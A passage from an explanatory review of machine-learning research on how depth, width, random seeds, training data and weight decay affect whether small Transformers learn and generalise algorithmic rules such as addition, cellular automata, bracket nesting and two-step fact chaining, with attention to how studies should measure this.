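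The experiment also doesn't prove that one-layer models always fail. If 1% of one-layer runs could succeed, 250 seeds would all fail about 8% of the time. But about three-quarters of the two-layer runs succeeded, which is a large difference. The number of weights is unlikely to explain it, because widening the single layer also added weights.

A two-layer network can represent the counting rule at the lengths tested, but a quarter of the two-layer runs still failed to learn it. Adding more layers reduced the number of these failures. Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L conjecture gives no reason to expect gains from depth once a network can represent the program. The extra layers may have made the rule easier to find, but the extra weights could have had the same effect.

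### Wider networks that succeed less often

For counting, Zhao and colleagues also fixed the depth at four layers and varied the width from 64 to 1,024. The mean score on counts of 60 fell and then rose as the networks got wider. This dip came entirely from the share of successful runs, which fell and then recovered. Among successful runs, the mean score rose throughout.

In the invented example, suppose that widening a network raises the score of a successful run from 90% to 95% but lowers the share of runs that succeed from 60% to 30%. The mean score over all runs falls from 56% to 32%, even though the best networks improve. A study that reported only the best run at each width would show only the improvement.

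Increasing depth produced no such dip in counting, at least at the one width and five depths tested. Over part of the range, then, widening the layers made success less likely while adding layers made it more likely, although both add weights. This is some evidence that depth matters apart from size. On addition, however, the share of successes rose with both width and depth, so the gains there could come from size alone.

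The dip also complicates parameter-matched comparisons. Narrowing a network to compensate for extra layers may itself raise or lower the chance of success, depending on the starting width. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments over hundreds of seeds with the number of weights held constant.

### The same variation on 100-digit sums

The seed can matter even more when the test goes further beyond the training lengths. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) trained six-layer networks on sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on up to 100. It used reversed digits, place markers and a more flexible position encoding. The best run got more than 98% of the 100-digit sums right.

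That was the best of ten runs with the same data in the same order but different initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly, and two ended up near zero. A second experiment combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders. Results differed between data orders even when the initial weights were the same, though some initial weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also fluctuated during training, so the results here also depended on when training stopped.

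Excluding the two runs that scored near zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and the mistakes showed no systematic pattern. We would expect such mistakes from a network that follows a generally correct procedure but makes occasional errors, so a score of, say, 80% does not necessarily mean that the network relies on a shortcut.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues also compared networks with 2, 5, 25 and 268 million weights. The largest, with 16 layers, did worse on long sums than the 25-million network when both used the best position encoding, and its results varied about as much between runs. The two smallest networks happen to differ only in depth, since both have vectors of length 256 but one has two layers and the other has four. After training on up to 40 digits, the two-layer network got worse as the sums got longer, while the four-layer one reached 80% accuracy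 on 100 digits. When trained on up to 10 digits, the two-layer network did better than the four-layer one. These results are the best of five runs at each size, so they don't show how often each network does this well.

Later work also found large differences between seeds. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks learned addition on short numbers alongside related tasks on longer ones. Even with identical data, their ability to add the longer numbers varied considerably across five seeds. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), Goo, Yun and Jung trained networks that combine attention with a recurrent memory to keep a running total modulo 5 on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Over seven seeds, mean accuracy at length 80 was 69%, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Adding a longer-range form of attention in the top layer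 cut the standard deviation to 8 points but left the mean almost unchanged.

### Cases where extra layers lower the odds

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, offer an explanation for why larger networks succeed more often. They examined language models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to repeat a string, while all ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. The ability appeared suddenly, when certain attention heads began to attend to the right tokens. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before reproduced most of the ability. The researchers suggest that each head learns patterns separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to learn a useful one.

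If so, adding layers should help by adding heads, but it doesn't always. In one task from Baherwani and colleagues, the network receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. A one-layer network learned this reliably, but networks of the same width with 8 or 12 layers had not learned it after 10,000 steps. They suspect that passing information through several attention layers makes a simple pattern harder to find. More layers did help on a cellular-automaton task with many rules. These results come from three seeds per depth and measure training loss, so they concern whether networks get stuck, not whether they generalise out of distribution.

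*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) tested generalisation by training small Transformers to apply two permutations of 16 symbols in succession. The permutations came from a fixed set of eight, and the networks trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs and were tested on the other 19. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, strongly affected the results. When it was applied in the middle of training, two-layer networks typically got 74% to 93% of the unseen pairs right, while four-layer networks averaged about 50% and varied more between seeds.

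Two layers are evidently enough for this task, so the deeper networks did not lack capacity. The settings may have put the deeper networks at a disadvantage, because Ali had chosen the scale of the initial weights from two-layer runs. That scale alone can change how many seeds succeed. In two-layer networks, all 12 seeds scored at least 84% at one scale, but only 8 of 12 passed 50% at a smaller one. A fair comparison of depths may require tuning such settings separately for each depth.

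### What one to five seeds can show

Suppose again that 30% of shallow networks and 60% of deeper ones succeed. With one run of each, the deeper network wins 42% of the time and the shallow one 12%. In the remaining 46%, both succeed or both fail, and depth seems to make no difference.

Five runs at each depth are better but still unreliable. The deeper networks have more successes about 75% of the time, the two depths tie about 15% of the time, and the shallow networks have more about 9% of the time. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the difference must be at least four successes. That would happen in only about 8% of such experiments, even though the deeper networks really are twice as likely to succeed. With 200 runs at each depth, the observed gap of about 30 percentage points would have a standard error of less than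 5 points.

Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five runs succeeded. That criterion would make the two depths look almost the same, because at least one of five networks succeeds 83% of the time for the shallow networks and 99% of the time for the deeper ones.

Small studies can still detect a large effect that appears consistently across many conditions, such as the gain from a second layer in Petty and colleagues' networks. A single odd result, such as their 6-layer network's score on passivization, deserves much less weight.

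## Tests against a known rule, scored on complete answers

Scoring only complete answers can exaggerate small differences between runs, so Zhao and colleagues checked their results with a continuous measure. But a network can get nearly all the single digits or cells right without having learned the rule. Guo and Liu (2026) compared the two kinds of score in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, using automata whose exact rules they knew.

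Each automaton is an 8×8 grid of cells with value 0 or 1. Opposite edges join, so every cell has eight neighbours. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and on how many of its neighbours are 1, which gives 2 × 9 = 18 possible situations. A rule assigns a next value to each situation, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, including Conway's Game of Life. Guo and Liu trained networks on a random half of the rules and tested them on the other half. The network receives eight successive frames of the grid and has to generate the next eight. An answer counts as correct only if all 8 × 64 = 512 cells are right.

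As in Burtsev's experiment, the network has to infer an unseen rule from the frames, which makes this a demanding in-distribution test. The Transformers generate one cell at a time, with a new pass for each, so predicting further ahead needs no extra layers. Guo and Liu kept only test cases whose observed frames include every situation that matters for the answer, so a perfect score is possible.

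### What a score per cell leaves out

If a network gets 99.9% of cells right and its errors are independent, it gets about 60% of 512-cell answers entirely right (0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60). At 99.8% per cell, it gets about 36% entirely right.

Guo and Liu trained a four-layer version of LifeGPT, a published Transformer design, on their task. They report 99.8% accuracy per cell and 64% complete answers. Independent errors would give only 36% complete answers at that accuracy. Errors did cluster within answers for two of the three seeds, but less than these averages suggest, because much of the gap comes from rounding and averaging. The mean per-cell accuracy is 99.87%, which Guo and Liu rounded down to 99.8%. One seed scored 99.99% per cell and completed 95% of answers, as independent errors would predict. The other two scored 99.82% and 99.80% per cell and completed 51% and 47% of answers, compared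 with the 40% and 36% that independent errors would predict.

(The per-cell score comes from predictions that start from the correct history, while the complete answers build on the network's own predictions. This doesn't distort the comparison if both cover the same frames. Until the first mistake the two histories are identical, so an answer is complete exactly when every prediction from the correct history is right.)

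Errors clustered much more in a convolutional network that got 96.4% of cells right. If its errors were independent, it would get about one answer in 200 million entirely right, but it got 18.9% entirely right. Some cases are evidently far easier than others. Even a network that does not use the evidence about the rule gets 4.1% of answers entirely right.

Per-cell scores can also rank networks in the wrong order. Guo and Liu adapted Burtsev's Transformer design to their task, and the seed with the best per-cell score reached 98.2%, higher than the convolutional network. That seed got only 4% of answers entirely right, no more than a network that ignores the evidence.

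A wrong rule can score so well partly because some situations are rare. Every imperfect run of an improved convolutional network made most of its first errors on one of the two rarest situations, which each account for about 0.2% of cells. A network that always got one of these situations wrong and everything else right would score 99.8% per cell. That situation would come up about once per answer on average, but often in some automata and never in others.

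### Networks with two to eight layers

Guo and Liu's standard Transformers read the frames as one long sequence of cells. The table shows the percentage of answers they completed on unseen rules after 40,000 training steps.

| Layers | Vector length | Weights | Three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.17M | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 | 25.8 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.92M | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 | 85.6 |
| 6 | 192 | 2.87M | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 | 37.3 |
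| 8 | 256 | 6.58M | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 | 52.7 |

Networks of all four sizes got every answer entirely right on the Game of Life alone, which has a fixed rule. Two layers are therefore enough to apply one known rule, and the hard part is inferring an unknown one. Memorising the training rules does not explain the scores, since the networks did about equally well on new grids that followed those rules. The four-layer networks, for example, got 86.7% of these grids entirely right.

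Before running the experiment, Guo and Liu registered a prediction that accuracy would rise steadily with width, and therefore with depth, since they increased both together. Accuracy did not rise steadily. They also predicted that these networks would complete no more than about 5% of answers on unseen rules, which was far too low. They correctly predicted that no size would be perfect.

At both six and eight layers, one of the three seeds got stuck at 4.1%, the score a model gets by ignoring the evidence. Every run that got past this level did so within the first 18,000 steps. Without the stuck runs, the mean is 54% at six layers and 77% at eight, still below the four-layer mean. The larger networks may have needed more training, since one six-layer run rose from 49.0% to 88.3% when Guo and Liu repeated it with 200,000 steps. But two of the three eight-layer runs got stuck in the longer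 training, including one whose seed had succeeded in the shorter run. As on addition, the average depends heavily on how many runs fail.

An additional experiment varied depth and width separately, with one seed per condition and new grids for training rules. With vectors of length 64, going from two layers to six raised complete-answer accuracy from 21.0% to 66.2%. With vectors of length 192, it rose only from 46.1% to 51.0%. The narrow six-layer network did better than the wide two-layer one despite having about a third as many weights (roughly 0.37 million against 1.1 million, judging from the sizes in the table). This favours depth over width, but a single seed is weak evidence because the three six-layer seeds in the table ranged from 4% to 59%.

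### A perfect score with 2,625 weights

To predict a cell, a network can find an earlier cell in the same situation and copy what happened to it next. But the situation is in one frame and its outcome is in the next. An attention head selects positions by their keys and returns their values, and in an ordinary Transformer, a position's key and value both come from the same vector. At first, that vector encodes only the cell's own contents and position, so an earlier layer has to combine the situation with its outcome before a later layer can look them up.

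Guo and Liu built this link into a Transformer by taking each key from one frame and the corresponding value from the next. For example, if the current cell is 0 and has three neighbours that are 1, the attention head finds earlier cells in the same situation and retrieves the values they took in the next frame. With only 2,625 weights, the network got every answer fully correct on unseen rules with all three seeds.

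Besides the link between frames, the network had another advantage, a convolution that collected each cell's neighbours. To isolate the link's effect, Guo and Liu compared versions of a larger network that differed only in which frames each stored item covered. The larger network completed 87.9% of answers with one frame per item and at least 99.8% with two successive frames.

The standard Transformers improved greatly when Guo and Liu gave them the same information, by adding the cell's 3×3 neighbourhood in the previous frame to each input. The change added 704 weights to the two-layer network and raised its score from 25.8% to 99.9%. The four-layer network's score rose from 85.6% to 99.9%. None of the larger standard networks came close to 99.9% without the extra input.

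These results show that the task needs little capacity once the network has the right structure. They do not prove that the original two-layer network could have represented a solution, because the extra input did part of the computation. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by proving that a two-layer Transformer can gather the relevant neighbours in its first layer and match them against earlier cases in its second. Such a network can predict the next cell exactly if the rule is deterministic and the situation has occurred before. In the paper's experiments, trained two-layer Transformers without a built-in link continued automata with unseen rules almost perfectly in one and two dimensions.

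So training can find the link with two layers, but Guo and Liu's two-layer network may have been too narrow. For a 3×3 neighbourhood, Kazemian and colleagues' constructions use 12 attention heads, or one head followed by a feed-forward stage with up to 3,459 units. Guo and Liu's standard networks had four heads, though the rules they tested may need less width because they depend only on how many neighbours are 1.

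The larger networks probably did not fail for lack of capacity. When Guo and Liu encoded each cell's row and column separately in the four-layer network, all three seeds completed at least 98.8% of answers. The six-layer and eight-layer networks were deeper and wider, so they could probably have represented an equally good solution, but training did not find one.

Extra attention steps helped in another of Guo and Liu's tests. The observed frames omitted a situation that the network needed, but Guo and Liu gave the rules a regularity that made its outcome predictable. If three or four neighbours are 1, a cell that is 1 has the opposite outcome from a cell that is 0. The network therefore has to look up the outcome for the other cell value and reverse it. After training that included such cases, the tiny network got 42.2% of answers entirely right. Versions with two and four attention steps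 in sequence got 79.6% and 94.1%.

When Guo and Liu gave the rare cases more weight in the training loss, the two-step network reached 99.2%, so two steps were already enough to represent a nearly perfect solution. The further gain from four steps under the ordinary loss therefore came from easier training, though the extra parameters may have contributed as much as the extra depth.

### Learning a case that training never shows

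Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, withheld part of the rule itself from training. The main automaton is a row of 101 cells. Each cell's new value is the parity (XOR) of its own old value and those of its two neighbours, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and left out the training signal wherever it occurred. All the networks had two layers, so the experiment shows what training can achieve at a fixed depth.

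Guessing from similar patterns cannot work here, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. Suppose the hidden pattern is 110, whose correct outcome is 0. Its three nearest neighbours, 010, 100 and 111, all have outcome 1. The three patterns that differ in two places have outcome 0, and the one that differs in all three has outcome 1. A vote of all seven is therefore wrong by four to three. Gray proves that any weighted vote gives the wrong answer or a tie if closer patterns count at least as much as more distant ones.

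The network can still learn the hidden outcome indirectly. During training, its predictions for one row became its input for the next. If it was wrong about 110, it also made mistakes in the next row, including at cells where it did receive a training signal. Correcting those mistakes pushed it towards the right outcome for 110. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two successive rows determined the hidden outcomes in every sample tested, while one row never did. The title therefore needs some qualification, because the training data implied the hidden outcome even though the networks never saw it directly.

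Two layers can be enough to learn the hidden pattern, but success depends on the pattern, the seed and the length of training. After 220 passes through the data, 47 of 60 runs succeeded, meaning that they got the hidden pattern right at least 70% of the time. The best runs reached 100%. The 60 runs covered six of the eight patterns, with ten seeds each. All 40 runs on four of the patterns succeeded, but only seven of the 20 on 000 and 111 did. After 50 passes, only eight of 80 runs over all eight patterns succeeded.

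Gray also fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two networks with perfect scores and reports zero error as confirmation that they compute XOR. The polynomial has eight coefficients, enough to match any outputs for eight patterns, so the zero error alone is not evidence that the networks compute XOR. The coefficients do have the form that XOR requires, but the perfect scores already implied this.

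The clearest evidence that indirect training helps comes from a different rule, which depends on five cells and so has 32 patterns. Gray hid eight of them. Networks trained to predict only one row scored 63.1% on the hidden patterns, about the same as the 62.5% they would get by always giving the more common answer. Networks trained over four rows scored 96.7%, and all ten seeds succeeded. These networks passed on their predictions as probabilities. When Gray rounded the predictions to 0 or 1 first, the mean score fell to 65.5% and only one of ten seeds succeeded. The proof about similar patterns doesn't cover this rule, so the 96.7% score alone doesn't rule out every form of guessing from similarity.

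The networks' scores also depended on how many patterns Gray hid. They still scored 99.8% with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but with 16 hidden they averaged 55.3% and none of the ten seeds succeeded. Gray attributes the drop to the loss of indirect evidence about the missing cases.

A second experiment tested networks on new combinations of familiar operations. Each problem applied two operations in sequence to whole numbers between 0 and 63. The seven operations, which included XOR and shifting the binary digits one place to the left, gave 49 ordered pairs. The network had to identify the two operations from numbers in a worked example, then apply the second one to a new number. It wrote out intermediate results, so it could use more than one pass. Gray left out each pair in turn, trained networks on the other 48, and tested them on the one left out.

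The networks averaged 41.8% accuracy on the held-out pairs, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on the pair, while the best similarity-based method averaged 4.3%. Some of what the networks learned about the operations therefore carried over to new pairs. But they had not learned to combine the operations reliably, since their accuracy was much higher on familiar pairs, at 88–94%. When Gray removed the intermediate results from training, accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

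The training data contained enough information to do much better. Gray wrote a program that estimated each operation from the training examples and then tried every possible pair. On the seven held-out pairs that Gray reports in detail, the program scored at least 99.2%.

### When a held-out score supports the claim

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that systems meant to reason should be correct on every valid input, a standard called exact learning. Ordinary training minimises the average error over a distribution of inputs, whereas exact learning minimises the error on the worst input, which amounts to doing well on every possible test distribution. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network meets this standard, because the average may include very few of the inputs on which the network fails.

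A finite test can still put an upper limit on the error rate for inputs of the same kind. Guo and Liu's tiny network got all 2,048 test answers completely right with each seed. For a single trained network, this gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.15%. The result gives no guarantee for other kinds of input, such as larger grids.

To support the claim that a network has learned the rule, a test must also include inputs on which plausible shortcuts fail. In Gray's parity test, guessing from similarity gets the hidden pattern wrong every time, so a perfect score is much stronger evidence than the same score on a random sample of familiar patterns. But it rules out only the shortcuts the test was designed to catch.

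Even a network that follows the rule correctly may score below 100% if the input does not determine the answer. Guo and Liu filtered out such cases, which would otherwise have made up about a third of the total. On unfiltered cases, a network with hand-set detectors completed only 80.3% of answers, although it was perfect whenever the observed frames contained the necessary evidence. A trained network with the same score could have learned the procedure equally well.

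Kazemian and colleagues calculated the best possible prediction for automata with an element of chance. Suppose a situation c has occurred n_c times and the next value was y in n_c,y of them. If cells can take V values, the best estimate of the probability that the next value is y is

(n_c,y + α) / (n_c + Vα)

where α describes how the researchers drew the random rules. With two possible values and α = 1, a situation that led to 1 in three of four cases gives a probability of 4/6, or about 67%. If the situation has never occurred, the formula gives 50%. The trained networks came very close to these probabilities, which is good evidence that they had learned to infer the rules, even though nobody could predict every cell correctly.

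A network's errors can help show why it falls short of the best possible score. A network with one missing case and a network that makes rare random errors both fail the standard that György and colleagues propose, but only the first has a systematic gap in its rule. Guo and Liu found a third kind of failure in a two-layer network that read each frame through a convolution. The network had learned roughly the right procedure but carried it out too imprecisely to use scarce evidence. It got 7–23% of cells wrong, depending on the seed, when the relevant situation had occurred only once in the observed transitions, but none when it had occurred 17 times or more. Its attention was spread too widely, so many similar situations could outweigh the one that matched exactly.

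## Training data that fits two rules, and the circuits networks learn from it

Guo and Liu filtered their test cases so that the observed frames always determined the answer. Other researchers instead make their training data ambiguous by choosing examples that all fit two rules. They then test out of distribution using only inputs on which the rules disagree. A network that follows the intended rule scores near 100%, and one that follows the other rule scores near zero, so even that score shows that the network has learned something systematic.

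### Turning statements into questions

Zhao and colleagues applied this design to English grammar. Their networks turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give the right answer here. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, the correct one for English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Every question in the training data fits both rules.

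The test uses statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The networks write the question one word at a time, but they have to choose the auxiliary in the first pass.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per setting, each for 600,000 steps. The three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The deeper networks were therefore more consistent, though some consistently followed the wrong rule. As on addition, the mean could have hidden this split, because if 70% of runs scored 100% and the rest scored 0%, their average would be the same as that of the three-layer networks.

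Zhao and colleagues conclude that three layers lack the capacity for either rule. That may be too strong, since they also report that few three-layer seeds reached 100%. If any did, three layers are enough for the hierarchical rule, and the other seeds failed to learn it. They also interpret any score between 0% and 100% as inconsistent use of the two rules, but a network could score 70% by consistently following a third rule.

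The rest of the training data also affected which rule the networks learned. Besides forming questions, the networks practised copying statements, which could include sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing. Copying such a sentence doesn't reveal which auxiliary to move in a question. Yet when only 10% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle like this, the seeds split between 0% and 80–100%. Presumably the network has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun to predict these sentences, and can reuse that ability for questions. Even when all the copied statements were of this kind, some seeds still followed the linear rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) had already argued in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that earlier work put too much weight on architecture and too little on data.

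In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found on two datasets that average hierarchical generalisation improved with depth and then declined. It could also appear long after accuracy on the training distribution had levelled off, a delay known as grokking. They suggest that earlier studies reported complete failure partly because training stopped too soon and partly because the networks were too shallow or too deep. The decline is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' six-layer result, since they tested only three to six layers and the decline may start at greater depths. The falling average doesn't show whether the deeper networks became less consistent or followed the linear rule more often.

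### Counting brackets or nesting them

An experiment with brackets shows more clearly what an extra layer can change. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small networks to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket. The string `(())()` is valid under both rules, but `)(` is valid only under the counting rule.

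Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The 1,000 test strings satisfied only the counting rule and were no longer than the training strings. The score counts "invalid" as correct, so a network that follows the nesting rule gets 100% and one that follows the counting rule gets 0%.

A network can apply the nesting rule by keeping a running balance, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The balance must end at zero and never fall below it. The network has to find the balance at every position before it can check whether any is negative, so the rule takes two dependent steps. Two layers are enough in principle, even if every head attends equally to all earlier positions, because counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1 gives an average with the same sign as the balance. A single layer can compare the total numbers of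 opening and closing brackets at the end of the string, but it probably can't check the balance at every position along the way.

Li and colleagues trained 90 networks at each depth from one to three layers, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks most often scored around 90% on the test, and only 2% scored below 20%. Scores varied widely among the three-layer networks. Thirteen scored at least 90%, compared with fifteen of the two-layer networks, but another twenty scored below 10%.

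The second layer therefore seems to remove a capacity limit. Adding a third hardly changed the number of networks that came close to the nesting rule, but it made the counting rule much more common. Capacity cannot explain this, since the third layer could pass its input through unchanged. Most of the networks that came close to the nesting rule still made some errors, and only three of the 270 networks labelled every test string as the rule requires.

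Weight decay made the networks more alike, but the rule it favoured depended on the number of layers. With two layers it favoured nesting, and at the strongest setting all the networks leaned towards it. With one or three layers it favoured counting. If weight decay pushes networks towards simple solutions, the simplest rule must also depend on the number of layers, which is a problem for theories in which training picks the shortest rule by one fixed measure.

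The seed also mattered. Li and colleagues varied the initial weights and the data order separately, and found that either could change the test score by more than 90 percentage points.

Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay scored about 55% and gave nearly identical answers. They called a test string valid if it began with an opening bracket and invalid otherwise, and about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. An intermediate score can therefore come from consistent use of a third rule, which might also explain the 70% in the question experiment. These networks cannot have used this rule in distribution, because it would have mislabelled half of the invalid strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks later learned to override it, but only on familiar kinds of string. If so, no single rule describes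 what such a network has learned.

### Copying by position or by content

In these experiments, the rule a network learned varied with depth, weight decay and seed. Kawata, Song and colleagues (*From Shortcut to Induction Head*, 2025) held the network fixed and varied only the data. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Their task requires this operation. Each sequence contains random filler, a special trigger token, an output token, more filler, and the trigger again, after which the network must produce the output token.

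In training, the two stretches of filler always have the same length ℓ. If ℓ is 3, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the output token is at position 5. For any ℓ, the output token is the middle token of the sequence, so a network can find it from the position of the second trigger alone. This positional shortcut is always right in training but fails on test sequences whose two stretches of filler differ in length.

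Kawata and colleagues proved that, for a simplified one-layer network, the outcome depends on how varied the filler lengths are. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ, their measure is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ)

where the maximum and the sum run over all the lengths in the training data. If every sequence has ℓ = 3, then R = 1. If the lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 8, R falls to about 0.27.

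This is because the shortcut needs a separate link for every length, such as from position 9 to position 5 or from 11 to 6, and training strengthens each link only on sequences of that length. The induction head uses the same link from one trigger to the other at every length, so all the sequences strengthen it. R compares the strongest positional link with this combined one. If there are several different triggers, the induction head needs a link for each, which weakens it. The network generalises when R is below a threshold roughly inversely proportional to the number of triggers, and it fails on some test sequences when R is above a second threshold of the same order.

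The shortcut fits every training sequence however varied the lengths are, but variety makes it harder to learn than the general rule. Zhou and colleagues' diversity condition for RASP-L programs, by contrast, requires the data to rule out the shortcut.

The theorem covers only one large update to each of two weight matrices. It also assumes that the network receives the identity of the previous token at each position, because an induction head normally needs two layers. With an ordinary three-layer Transformer and standard training, more varied lengths again improved accuracy on the test, but more gradually. Kawata and colleagues did not compare depths. Their result suggests that once a network has enough layers for an induction head, the variety of the data strongly affects whether the network learns one.

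### Facts that the upper layers never stored

A network can also learn the intended procedure but be unable to apply it to some of the facts it has learned. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that chain two facts. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, the network should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born. It answers in a single pass, without writing down "Michelle" first.

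The researchers invented 2,000 entities and generated 20 random facts about each, or 40,000 facts in all. They trained an eight-layer network on every fact separately and on many two-step questions that combined facts from a 95% subset. The in-distribution test used new combinations of facts from that subset. The out-of-distribution test combined facts from the other 5%, which had appeared in training only separately.

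After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted the training data, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had not risen above 9.2%. That accuracy became nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions was still zero after two million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues examined the vectors inside the network. They converted intermediate vectors into tokens as if each vector were the network's final output, which shows what it most strongly represents. They also replaced single vectors with ones from a run on a different input and recorded how often the answer changed. Researchers call the parts that matter a circuit.

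In the circuit they found, the first five layers look up the first fact and produce the intermediate entity, Michelle in the example. The last three layers then use that entity to look up the second fact. Early in training, the network probably memorised the answers to most two-step questions, and the second lookup developed gradually during the long training that followed.

Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored in the lower ones and need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second step. Training rewards the network for storing that copy only if the fact occurs as a second step in some training question, and the facts in the remaining 5% never do. Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers still identified the right intermediate entity on the out-of-distribution questions, so the network failed at the second step, as this explanation predicts.

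Lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. The 5% is 2,000 facts, and the upper layers had already stored copies of most or all of the other 38,000.

It also follows that adding separate layers won't necessarily help. An extra layer provides more room for facts, but the training loss is the same whether or not the network copies the missing facts into it, and weight decay discourages storing anything that doesn't reduce the loss. Larger networks trained by Wang and colleagues learned in fewer steps but generalised in the same way. The 16- and 24-layer networks in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* also had to chain facts, and they too failed out of distribution. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers addresses the cause more directly, because it lets both lookups use the same stored facts.

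A second task, comparing two entities, supports this account. For example, the network may have to say which of two people is older. Unlike in chaining, neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in the upper ones. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact. An eight-layer network of the same design did generalise to facts it had never used in a comparison.

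Different training data may also help. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, a later study that also trained Transformers from scratch, reports that generalisation in the second step depends on whether the training questions include particular kinds of combination. This is to be expected if the upper layers store only what those questions require.

### How far to trust evidence from inside a network

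The circuit shows that Wang and colleagues' network can chain two facts and that it scored zero on their test because of the missing facts. The score alone could not have distinguished this problem from insufficient depth, which would call for a different remedy.

Internal evidence is often less complete than this. *Attend or Perish* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model from 2024, on six algorithmic tasks and compared its attention with a reference map of the earlier tokens needed for each step of a solution. The model wrote its answers step by step, so it could use many forward passes. It scored 97% on sums of two numbers with up to four digits, but under 2% on sums with five to ten digits. The share of its attention on the necessary tokens was 14% on the shorter sums and 8% on the longer ones.

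The paper concludes that the model had learned a seemingly correct algorithm but could not apply the same attention pattern to longer inputs. The evidence for a correct algorithm is fairly weak, since most of the attention went to unnecessary tokens even on short sums. The share of attention on necessary tokens also doesn't track accuracy across models. On a task of translating symbols with a given table, the fine-tuned model put 17% of its attention on the necessary tokens and scored 100% in distribution, while a model with the same architecture but no pretraining put 31% there and scored 4%.

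Comparisons within one model are more informative. When the fine-tuned model reversed long strings, the share of attention on the necessary tokens was about twice as high for correct answers as for wrong ones. In a task about tracking stored bits, the share was higher for wrong answers, but the model made very few errors there. The paper points out that attention to irrelevant tokens may be harmless, but that a model that ignores the necessary tokens altogether cannot be following the right algorithm. Attention maps are therefore better evidence that a model has not learned the rule than that it has.

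The timing of generalisation does not reliably show which circuit a network has learned either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can generalise after a long delay without using the two-step circuit, and can form the circuit without the delay. The networks in that study shared weights between layers, so the finding may not fully apply to ordinary Transformers.

Li and colleagues tested whether a network's attention heads can help predict how it will behave on new kinds of input. Using only in-distribution strings, they looked for heads whose attention at the end of a string depended on whether the running balance at each position was negative. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test. This was true among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks, so the heads helped predict behaviour beyond what depth alone could. No network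 had such a head in its first layer, which fits the idea that the nesting rule takes two steps.

But these heads did not always help the network apply the rule. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any such pattern. Accuracy on the test strings fell in networks whose heads favoured positions with a negative balance, as one would expect, since those positions reveal a nesting error. Accuracy rose in networks with another common type of head, which attends to positions where the balance has the same sign as at the end of the string. When the final balance is zero, as it is in all the test strings, these heads favour positions where the balance is not negative, so they may have drawn attention away from the errors. Changing all the heads at once makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one type, but changing one head at a time gave similar,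 weaker results.

The same intervention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.5% on average. A researcher who tried it only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered, but they mattered a great deal on the test strings. Across the networks, the effects in and out of distribution were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers may have to run the intervention on unfamiliar inputs to find out what a head does on them, and they could then measure accuracy on those inputs directly instead of using the head to predict it.

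## Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly

The lower and upper layers in Wang and colleagues' network could not share facts because they had separate weights. A looped Transformer reuses the same weights in a single block, often of only one or two layers. It applies the block to the input, then to the result, and so on for a chosen number of loops.

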